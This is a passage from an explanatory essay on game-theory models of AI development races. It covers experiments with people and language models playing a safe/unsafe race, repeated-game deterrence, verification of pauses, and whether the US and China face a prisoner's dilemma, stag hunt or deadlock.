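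"Social welfare" here means the developers' average payoff. Even when Han and colleagues let a setback harm others, the only others are rival developers. People who would suffer from an AI disaster without sharing the prize might well object to a 20% risk that both developers accept. The finding that regulation can do harm therefore applies to setbacks that stay mostly within the industry, such as a failed product. Applying it to a shared hazard would require an estimate of what outsiders stand to lose.

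Han and colleagues also assume that every developer is equally likely to race against every other. In real industries, a few large companies compete in many markets and most companies compete in only a few. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) modelled the same race on networks with this uneven pattern and found less unsafe development at almost every combination of speed and risk. On a regular grid, where each developer has the same number of rivals, the results were nearly the same as in Han and colleagues' model. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that a regulator might influence a whole industry by concentrating on a few participants.

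### An experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online played a version of this race in pairs, as rival companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either SAFE, which moved them one step forward, or UNSAFE, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

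Players also earned points in each round. If both chose safe, they got 1 point each, and if both chose unsafe, they got 2 each. If only one chose safe, that player got 0.6 and the other got 2.4.

A winner who had played unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their points, depending on the group. A winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk. The same rule applied to players who tied. Losers kept what they had earned in the rounds, however often they had played unsafe.

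The main analysis covers 338 participants. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two hypotheses, that people would play more safely when the risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among gambles, would predict how often they played unsafe. But participants played unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

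The researchers added the 10% group later, when they saw that people were not behaving as their model had predicted. This group played unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The researchers also ran the groups at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but 23% of the 60% group.

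When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data, the clearest was that people responded to their rival's choices. In one regression, the odds of playing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. People who played unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to do so later.

The evidence that falling behind makes players less safe, the effect that gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the regression leaves out the player's first move. A simpler regression accounts for both players' last moves but assumes that position has the same effect whatever those moves were. In that regression, players who were ahead played unsafe slightly more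 often, if anything. In the preregistered type of analysis, the effects of the rival's last move and the player's position both fell just short of significance.

In this experiment, a player who is behind has a reason other than fear to play unsafe. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who is going to lose anyway risks nothing by making an unsafe move, which earns 1.4 more points than a safe one whatever the rival does. Even a firm association between falling behind and playing unsafe would therefore not show that falling behind frightens people into taking risks.

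All the groups also played against a rival and differed only in the maximum risk, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have acted without competition.

### Which game the participants were playing

Fernández Domingos and Han point out that each round on its own is a deadlock. A player earns 2.4 for being unsafe while the other is safe (T), 2 if both are unsafe (P), 1 if both are safe (R) and 0.6 for being safe while the other is unsafe (S). Both players therefore earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe, and only the risk at the end can make it better for both to be safe.

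In a race of average length, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, which is half the prize plus 1 point for each of nine rounds. Two players who are always unsafe expect (1 − risk) × 68 points each. The two payoffs for a pair with one always-safe player and one always-unsafe player are calculated in the same way.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
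| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

When the maximum risk is 10%, players get a higher payoff if all play unsafe than if all play safe, so the most reckless group did not face a dilemma. For this pair of strategies, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk is between 13.2% and 51.5%, and none of the three groups faced a risk in that range.

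However, players could mix safe and unsafe moves, and playing unsafe occasionally is much more tempting than doing so in every round. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and each player chooses between never playing unsafe and doing so only in the first round. One unsafe move puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to win, and the risk of a setback is only one ninth of 90%, or 10%. A player who alone plays unsafe expects 99.4 points, while the other gets 8.6. If both play unsafe, each expects 54, and if neither does, each gets 59. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, as do those at a maximum risk of 60%. The experiment therefore did contain the temptation that race models describe, but it was a temptation to play unsafe once rather than in every round.

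It is still hard to explain why people were as unsafe at 90% as at 60%. At 90%, someone choosing between always being safe and always being unsafe should choose safety if there is even a 3% chance that the rival will. In a version of Han's model adapted to the experiment, a simulated population that strongly imitates success is unsafe 98% of the time at 60% but only 2% of the time at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han could bring the model close to the human results only by making imitation very weak and adding a lot of random behaviour.

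The experiment also lacks a shared hazard. A reckless player could take the prize from a careful rival but could not expose that rival to a disaster. The results therefore give some evidence of how people compete when only they would suffer from the risks they take. The experiment did not test how people behave when a rival would suffer too, which Fernández Domingos and Han list among the study's limitations.

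### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the race with large language models as the players. The researchers tested GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.4 nano from OpenAI, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic. Each model played against itself in 30 races, and the researchers compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people.

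People were unsafe 56% of the time in those rounds. GPT-5.4 nano was closest to the human rate, at 54%. The rate was 17% for GPT-5 nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and from 73% to 83% for the Gemini models. For five of the models, Pham and colleagues also give the rates at each level of risk over the whole race. The human figures in the table leave out the first round.

| Players | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
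|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, whereas people did not become safer between 60% and 90%. Claude Opus 5 changed the most, from unsafe in almost every decision at the lowest risk to unsafe in almost none at the highest. If a pair must be either always safe or always unsafe, it also gets the highest payoff by being unsafe at the lowest risk and safe at the highest.

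People differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of moves and positions. People's races included all eleven, whereas 95% of GPT-5 nano's races fell into three and nearly all of the two Claude models' races fell into two. A model whose average is similar to the human one may still compete differently. GPT-5.4 nano's average was very close to the human average, but its races often fitted none of the eleven patterns.

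The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, while the gap between the players best predicted what GPT-5 nano would do. Even with such information, the researchers could predict people's choices only slightly better than chance.

The models' instructions mattered more than any of this. Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive they were playing was very cautious or very fond of risk. Changing the description from most to least cautious raised the rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer using such models to simulate an AI race could get almost any result it wanted by rewording the prompt.

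It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension only in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated the expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. Armstrong and colleagues and Han and colleagues both predict that extra rivals usually make a race less safe. GPT-5 nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4 nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players, but this is weak evidence against the prediction because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

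## Rivals who can watch and answer each other

In the RAND study's one-shot model, each country chooses its pace once, so neither can punish the other for racing. Real governments and companies keep revising their plans, and each can respond to what the other has just done. If they care enough about the future, the threat of punishment can sustain restraint even when each round alone is a prisoner's dilemma.

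### How the future can deter racing

Suppose two rivals play the same prisoner's dilemma round after round, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, and add up what they earn. A conditional strategy depends on what happened in earlier rounds. A player using "grim trigger" shows restraint until the other races, then races forever. A player using "tit for tat" starts by showing restraint, then copies the other's last move.

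Against a grim trigger, you earn 3 in every round as long as you restrain. If you race, you earn 4 once and then at most 2 in each later round. You gain T − R = 1 now and lose R − P = 1 in every round after that. If δ is the probability, after each round, that there will be another, you can expect δ/(1 − δ) further rounds. Restraint is at least as good as racing when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P),

which is one half with these payoffs. If the rivalry is more likely than not to continue after each round, neither player gains by being the first to race. Impatience raises the bar. A player who values each round's payoff 20% less than the previous round's needs δ to be at least 62.5%. The threat is credible because once both players expect to race forever, neither gains by stopping alone.

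The folk theorem generalizes this result. In a game with no known last round, players who are patient enough can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. Abraham and colleagues cite a version that Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986. The theorem shows that restraint is possible but not that it will happen, because racing in every round is also an equilibrium.

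The argument fails if both players know which round is the last. In that round they have no future cooperation to protect, so both race. Knowing this, they have no reason to hold back in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won both of Axelrod's tournaments. The tournaments made conditional cooperation famous, but each program's score depended on the other entries, so the results are weak evidence about any particular technology race.

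Larger groups can use the same threat. In the earlier example of ten actors, each gets 0 if all restrain and −7 if all race, and one that races alone gets 2. If the other nine would respond by racing forever, a 22% chance of another round is enough to deter any one actor from racing first. But all nine have to notice that one actor has raced and be willing to end everyone's restraint in response.

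### When one side can win for good

A threat to race next year is unlikely to deter a country that expects to have won by then. The repeated model of Abraham and colleagues accounts for this by ending the game when AGI arrives. In each round, two countries choose their pace. With probability p, AGI does not arrive and they play again. Otherwise, one of them builds it and the game ends. As in the one-shot model, the winner gets A, the runner-up gets B, and both lose c if either was racing when AGI arrived. The slower country's chance of winning is x.

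Suppose both countries use the grim trigger. A country that cheats improves its odds of winning only if AGI arrives in that same round, before its rival can respond. From the next round on, both race, so their odds are even again, but the danger remains until AGI arrives. If we leave out any returns before AGI, the threat keeps both countries restrained when

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

With the earlier numbers (A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3), a country that decides only once shows restraint only if c is above 1.6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the threat works whenever c is above 0.16. At c = 1, where the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, the threat works as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below 62.5%.

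A round here is the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. The threat of a response is therefore strong if AGI is years away and rivals can respond within months, but weak if AGI might arrive before anyone notices the cheating.

Early returns from racing can undo this. Suppose a racing country earns an extra 0.1 in every round before AGI arrives. With a 10% chance of arrival each round, it can expect nine such rounds, worth 0.9. At c = 1, if both countries race, each can expect 6 − 1 + 0.9 = 5.9, slightly less than the 6 from mutual restraint. But the country that starts the race also gets 0.16 from its brief head start, which brings its total to 6.06, so the threat of a race doesn't deter it. A longer wait for AGI makes restraint easier if restraint pays at least as well as racing in the meantime, and harder if racing pays better.

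The model probably overstates how well the threat works. In the model, a country's chance of winning depends only on how fast each country chooses to go in the current round, so a country that cheats loses its lead once its rival responds. A real country that had raced in secret for a year would keep what it had learned.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study a race in which leads last. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed rate below full speed. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster may strike and permanently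 end their profits. The hazard stays the same or rises as the leading firm gets further ahead of the threshold.

A firm's profits rise as its own capability grows and fall as its rival's grows. Two firms that start at the threshold with equal capability can either race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing exactly as fast as safety improves. Which of these can last depends on the hazard.

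In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, safety advances at half of full speed. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate of 2, and each unit of its rival's lowers them at a rate of 1. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 than if both pace. If only one speeds up, its profits grow faster by 0.5 × 2 = 1. These two numbers are the boundaries between three cases:

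- If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not. Both firms earn more in a race than they would by pacing, so they are in a deadlock.
- If the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The firms would earn more by pacing, but a firm whose rival will always race does best to race as well.
- If the hazard is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not, because a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

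When the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace the varying hazard with a single equivalent number, and the boundaries stay the same. They also find that faster safety progress and more patient firms favour pacing.

Because the firms count only their own lost profits, they would still race at a hazard of 0.4, which might be intolerable to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted any of the losses to others.

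In the middle case, pacing can last because each firm sees the other's speed immediately. If one speeds up, the other does too, so the first never gets the benefit of racing alone. Each firm is therefore choosing whether both pace or both race, and it prefers that both pace.

However, a firm cannot bring this about by slowing down alone. In the same example, with a hazard equivalent to 0.9, a slightly more capable firm could hold back until its rival caught up. If the rival then joined it in pacing, both would be safe from then on. If the rival kept racing and the more capable firm had to resume, it would earn about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. The more capable firm therefore slows down only if it expects the rival to join it.

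A pause can also come too late. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, pausing means a long wait during which existing systems remain dangerous, and the leading firm prefers to keep racing.

### Moves that stay hidden

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so it may be some time before rivals see a burst of speed. In another version of the model, a firm's progress becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk only after a fixed delay. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the same example, with a constant hazard above the threshold. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability.

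| Hazard | What can last if moves are visible at once | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing | Pacing never lasts |
| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | Pacing | No limit |

A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead, which it keeps after the rival responds. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing breaks down if a firm can secretly raise its profits by more than about 9% before the response takes effect. At 0.9, the threshold is about 84%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models. It remains an equilibrium for both firms to race at any delay, so quick disclosure makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

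Countries would have to rely on inspection to check whether their rivals were complying with limits on AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, some of them meant to find secret projects. Detection deters violations only if a response follows, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement, leaves open what that response should be.

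In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models both detection and response. Two countries agree to pause development, with illustrative payoffs of T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1 and S = 0.6. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country resumes development and the cheat gets P instead of T. A country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which is the same fraction as in the repeated game and is 32% here. Inspectors could therefore deter a government that makes this calculation even if they would probably fail to catch it cheating. A country that wants to be confident of stopping a breakout needs much better inspection.

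The time available for catching a cheat also shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding computing power. In Gan's scenario, a country that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating when the pause begins, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. If it starts two years into the pause, it needs only 5.7 months. Inspectors therefore have to work faster as the pause goes on to keep the same chance of catching it in time, and after about 19 months the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to the countries. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months, but at twice the cost it would fail from the start.

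The dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. The window shrinks only because computing power grows, so a pause that also froze computing power would keep it from shrinking.

### Three laboratories that fix their speed in advance

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how fast labs race when they cannot respond to one another over time. Three labs each choose once how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable during a "takeoff period". This period runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that finishes sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

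The racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximized their combined payoff, they would spend only 0.06% of it on capability research, the period would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

Besides ordinary impatience, the labs race for two reasons. They compete for the prize, and each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, since the rest falls on its two rivals. Removing the contest, so that the prize did not depend on speed, would cut the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. But if each lab first had to count all the hazard it added, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest after that would account for only 39% of the reduction. The order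 matters because a lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard responds more strongly to the prize.

| Risk of catastrophe in the race | Contest's share if removed first | If removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

These inputs are judgements about a scenario, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. This method attributes to the contest whatever impatience and the shared hazard cannot explain, which is partly why the contest's share is large. If the takeoff period were shorter than about 13 months, or the risk below about 12%, no strength of contest would reproduce the assumed speed.

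One lab's restraint does little to reduce the risk in this model. If one lab adopts the 0.06% share, its two rivals lower theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. The other two labs still compete for the prize, and a catastrophe at either one destroys all three. The three labs would not keep a voluntary pledge, because each would gain by speeding up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep such a pledge because breaking it sets off a race. The two models differ on voluntary restraint mainly because Gan's labs cannot threaten to respond with a race.

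Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which six AI and chip companies agreed in September 2026 to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as before. Audits could still reduce the risk by getting labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. But the labs would also raise research's share from 50% to 75%. Under a common rule, the same safety share would bring the risk down to 4%.

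The model probably overstates how much the labs would speed up, because it leaves out the revenue a real company would lose by moving computing power from customers to research. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, audits help by showing rivals what a firm has built but not yet released. The model omits this effect too, though rivals may not learn much from the accord's audits, because companies don't have to publish the results.

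Publishing the research itself would have a much larger effect. If every lab released its findings on capability immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In reality, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### When it helps to know about a rival

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about rivals usually makes the race more dangerous, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it helps firms hold back. The results are compatible because players in the two models learn different things and have different ways to respond.

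In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but choose a safety level only once, so a team with a rival close behind cannot offer to stay careful if the rival does too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn how fast a rival is going and can respond. A firm has less to gain from speeding up when it knows its rival will see this and can react. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach.

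Their result also depends on a model without luck, in which a small cut in safety can decide the race. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) add luck, so the weaker side sometimes wins. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut safety, or that they are close and cut it drastically. Compared with a race in which each state knows only its own capability, making capabilities public raises the risk only when a small lead nearly settles the outcome. Otherwise, it lowers the risk.

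The first atomic bomb shows how a mistaken belief about a rival can drive a race. The American government put speed ahead of caution partly because it did not know how close Germany was to a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

Better information about a rival's conduct can make a race harder to stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop developing but can never restart. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes. Faster news usually helps, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for its rival to stop first. When each firm has moderate doubts about whether the other would ever stop, a small improvement in monitoring can eliminate the equilibrium in which both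 stop immediately, although a large enough improvement restores it.

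## Which game are the United States and China playing over AI?

Whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on payoffs that nobody can observe directly. Much of the dispute is about artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in almost every mental skill. Many of those involved expect it to follow soon after AGI.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote this passage and divide the case into four assumptions:

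- Developers can build AGI soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its rivals do not gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate them.
- Each country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, because an authoritarian winner could make its domination permanent.
- At least one rival is already racing, or probably will.

A lead in AI could last because AI might take over AI research. A country a few months ahead could use its systems to design better ones and extend its lead before its rival caught up. Some analysts worry that the winner could then locate the other side's nuclear submarines, or build a missile defence without gaps, and so no longer fear retaliation.

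Aschenbrenner also thought that a lead would make AI safer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his remark that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country well ahead could use part of its lead for safety research, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the first step, because in it the winner can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is.

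American officials add that China would not keep an agreement. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in September 2026 that China had "already rejected" a slowdown. He thought a deal would be worse than those with the Soviet Union because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

### Premises from three different games

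Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets a payoff of 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. But some of the premises in that case do not fit a prisoner's dilemma.

Fear of a Chinese victory gives the United States a reason to prefer a mutual race to restraining alone (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock all have that ranking, so we cannot infer from this fear which of the three the United States is playing.

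Whether China is racing affects America's best choice in a stag hunt, where each side prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. In a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, America would do better to race even if China had stopped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that without a rival in a hurry, there would be no urgent need to race. Anyone who finds that obvious is probably describing a stag hunt.

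Other premises point to deadlock. AI promises early benefits such as cures and economic growth. Faster development might also help safety research, if researchers can only learn to control powerful systems by studying them. A side that is confident of winning may also prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. Trump declared in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that America was ahead and would stay there. A government that believes both claims has little reason to want a mutual slowdown, even one it could verify perfectly.

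Sacks's complaint about verification therefore fits poorly with Trump's confidence, because verification matters only to someone who would accept a treaty that worked.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable, while Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition could lead to disaster. If Kreps is right, the game may be a deadlock.

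### How likely the winner is to lose control

Suppose winning is worth 10 to a country, coming second is worth −5, and a world in which neither country builds superintelligence is worth 0. If the winner loses control of its system, both countries get −100. A country that races alone is sure to win, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. In the next table, only the chance that the winner loses control varies.

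| Chance of losing control | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 | 0 | 0.45 | −6.9 | Deadlock |
| 4% | 5.6 | 0 | −1.6 | −8.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 12% | −3.2 | 0 | −9.8 | −16.4 | Stag hunt |

The game changes from deadlock to a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of a loss of control reaches about 2.4%, and to a stag hunt at about 9%. The second threshold depends on how bad a loss of control would be. If its payoff were −1,000, a 1% chance would be enough to make the game a stag hunt.

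The value of second place does not affect that boundary. It depends on whether a country prefers mutual restraint or racing alone, and in neither case does the country come second. Dread of a Chinese victory therefore cannot turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise the amount of trust that restraint requires. At a 12% risk, America should hold back if it is more than 67% sure that China will. If second place were worth −20 instead of −5, it would need to be 80% sure. (In RAND's 2025 model, second place does affect the threshold, because two restrained countries still compete to build AGI, only more slowly.)

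*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that supporters of racing who accept the arithmetic cannot consistently believe both that the risk is small and that winning would bring a decisive military advantage. A country would gain such an advantage only if its AI improved extremely fast, since otherwise its rivals would keep up. Developers are also most likely to lose control when AI improves rapidly. And a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be a mortal threat to its own makers if it escaped. Anyone who considers winning more valuable because of this advantage should therefore also consider racing more dangerous.

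This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner, who expects a sudden leap. It is a weaker reply to people who want America to lead in chips, commercial AI and military software but don't expect superintelligence soon. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish general technological competition of this kind from a race to superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the claim that racing would help safety research. If a race doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to work with systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replaced them. Much of their work is also testing whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use to a country that would go ahead whatever the tests showed. Making AI systems obedient would not be enough either, because a ruler could misuse an obedient system or a rival could go to war to stop it. Rapid disruption could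 also bring down institutions, or people could gradually hand over power to AI even if every system followed its instructions.

They then revise their payoffs in three steps. The dangers of a race lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, which leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. Doubts about whether the winner could dominate everyone lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as the payoff for mutual restraint. Finally, the benefits of cooperation and deterrence raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which makes the game a stag hunt.

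The conclusion depends heavily on the last step. Before it, a country is indifferent between restraint and racing if its rival holds back, and the tie is broken only by the value of cooperation that the two countries have yet to establish. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are cautious in the first step, where they subtract the dangers only from a mutual race, although a country racing alone could also lose control of its system. Subtracting some of that danger from racing alone would produce a stag hunt even without any extra benefit from cooperation.

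### A country that leads and a country that follows

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while one that wins after pausing to maximize safety has no chance of causing one. They set the benefit of winning safely at 1 and measure the harm from a catastrophe against it.

The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give simple results for two equal countries when the prize is all or nothing and luck plays a small part. If the harm from a catastrophe is below 1.6, both countries race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A larger role for luck favours restraint, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the winner. If the parameter for luck doubles, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel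 and colleagues describe this parameter as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it.

The results change if one country is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both chose the same policy. The leader is then content with a mutual pause whatever the cost of a catastrophe, because it will probably win anyway. The follower joins the pause only if the cost is above 3.6. When the cost is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even though the follower races.

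If America is the leader, its officials could sincerely want a mutual pause and be right that China would refuse one. China could refuse simply because it was behind, even if it were no more reckless or aggressive than America. If second place were worth 30% as much as first, the follower's threshold would fall from 3.6 to 2.2, so sharing the benefits of AI might do more to bring China into a pause than warnings about danger.

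These thresholds are probably too low, because in the model a pause removes all the risk. If pausing left a 5% chance of catastrophe and racing kept the same speed advantage, the first threshold for two equal countries would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7.

In the model, a mutual pause is also easiest to sustain when the countries are exactly level. An article in Lawfare reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It argues that the closer two powers are in a military contest, the more sense it makes for them to call a truce and get the technology at about the same time, which would preserve the existing balance of power. On this view, a bargain becomes more attainable as China narrows the gap, which supporters of racing often treat as a reason to speed up.

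*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) concludes that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. In a stag hunt, restraint is rational only if each state is confident enough that the other will hold back too.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less optimistic. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which America and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the option of striking first, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation to limit the spread of AGI becomes possible only when he includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse or loss of control. Repetition can support restraint, as in the models of Abraham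 and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, but in Root's model it can also give rivals more occasions to fight. Root agrees with Katzke and Futerman that the danger the countries share is what could make them cooperate.

### How long a lead would last

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that building AGI first would let a country dominate a rival that was close behind. On an imaginary scale, an AI at level 30 might overwhelm a country at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also doubt that a country could get so far ahead, because catching up is generally easier than advancing the frontier and a rival can train its own models on the leader's output. The rival might also steal the leader's system, since AI companies are unlikely to soon be able to stop a determined foreign intelligence service.

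A rival that could not catch up might attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would cancel a country's nuclear deterrent, China or Russia would have good reason to strike American data centres or chip factories before America finished the project. They see only three reasons a rival might not strike: it fails to understand what is at stake, the leader hides the project, or the rival believes it might still win. The first contradicts the assumption that states know what superintelligence means, and a project so large is unlikely to stay hidden. If the rival believes it might still win, the race is close, so the leader can't be confident of victory.

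It is less clear that a government would take such a risk. Rendall and colleagues think leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it existed, and that neither America nor China would lightly attack a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. They think an attack would be much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. The danger of war therefore seems to rise as the case for racing gets stronger and more people in power believe it.

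### How bad second place would be

A country's fear of coming second depends on what it expects the winner to do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers whether America could reduce the risk of a preventive attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. In the earlier example, convincing China that second place was worth −5 instead of −20 would lower the trust it needed from 80% to 67%.

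That would be hard to do while Washington seeks "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as quoted in MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back* (2026). Even a sincere gesture can fail. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a crisis simulation in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a maritime dispute to reassure the Chinese team. The Chinese team thought the carrier was now better placed to attack and less exposed to retaliation.

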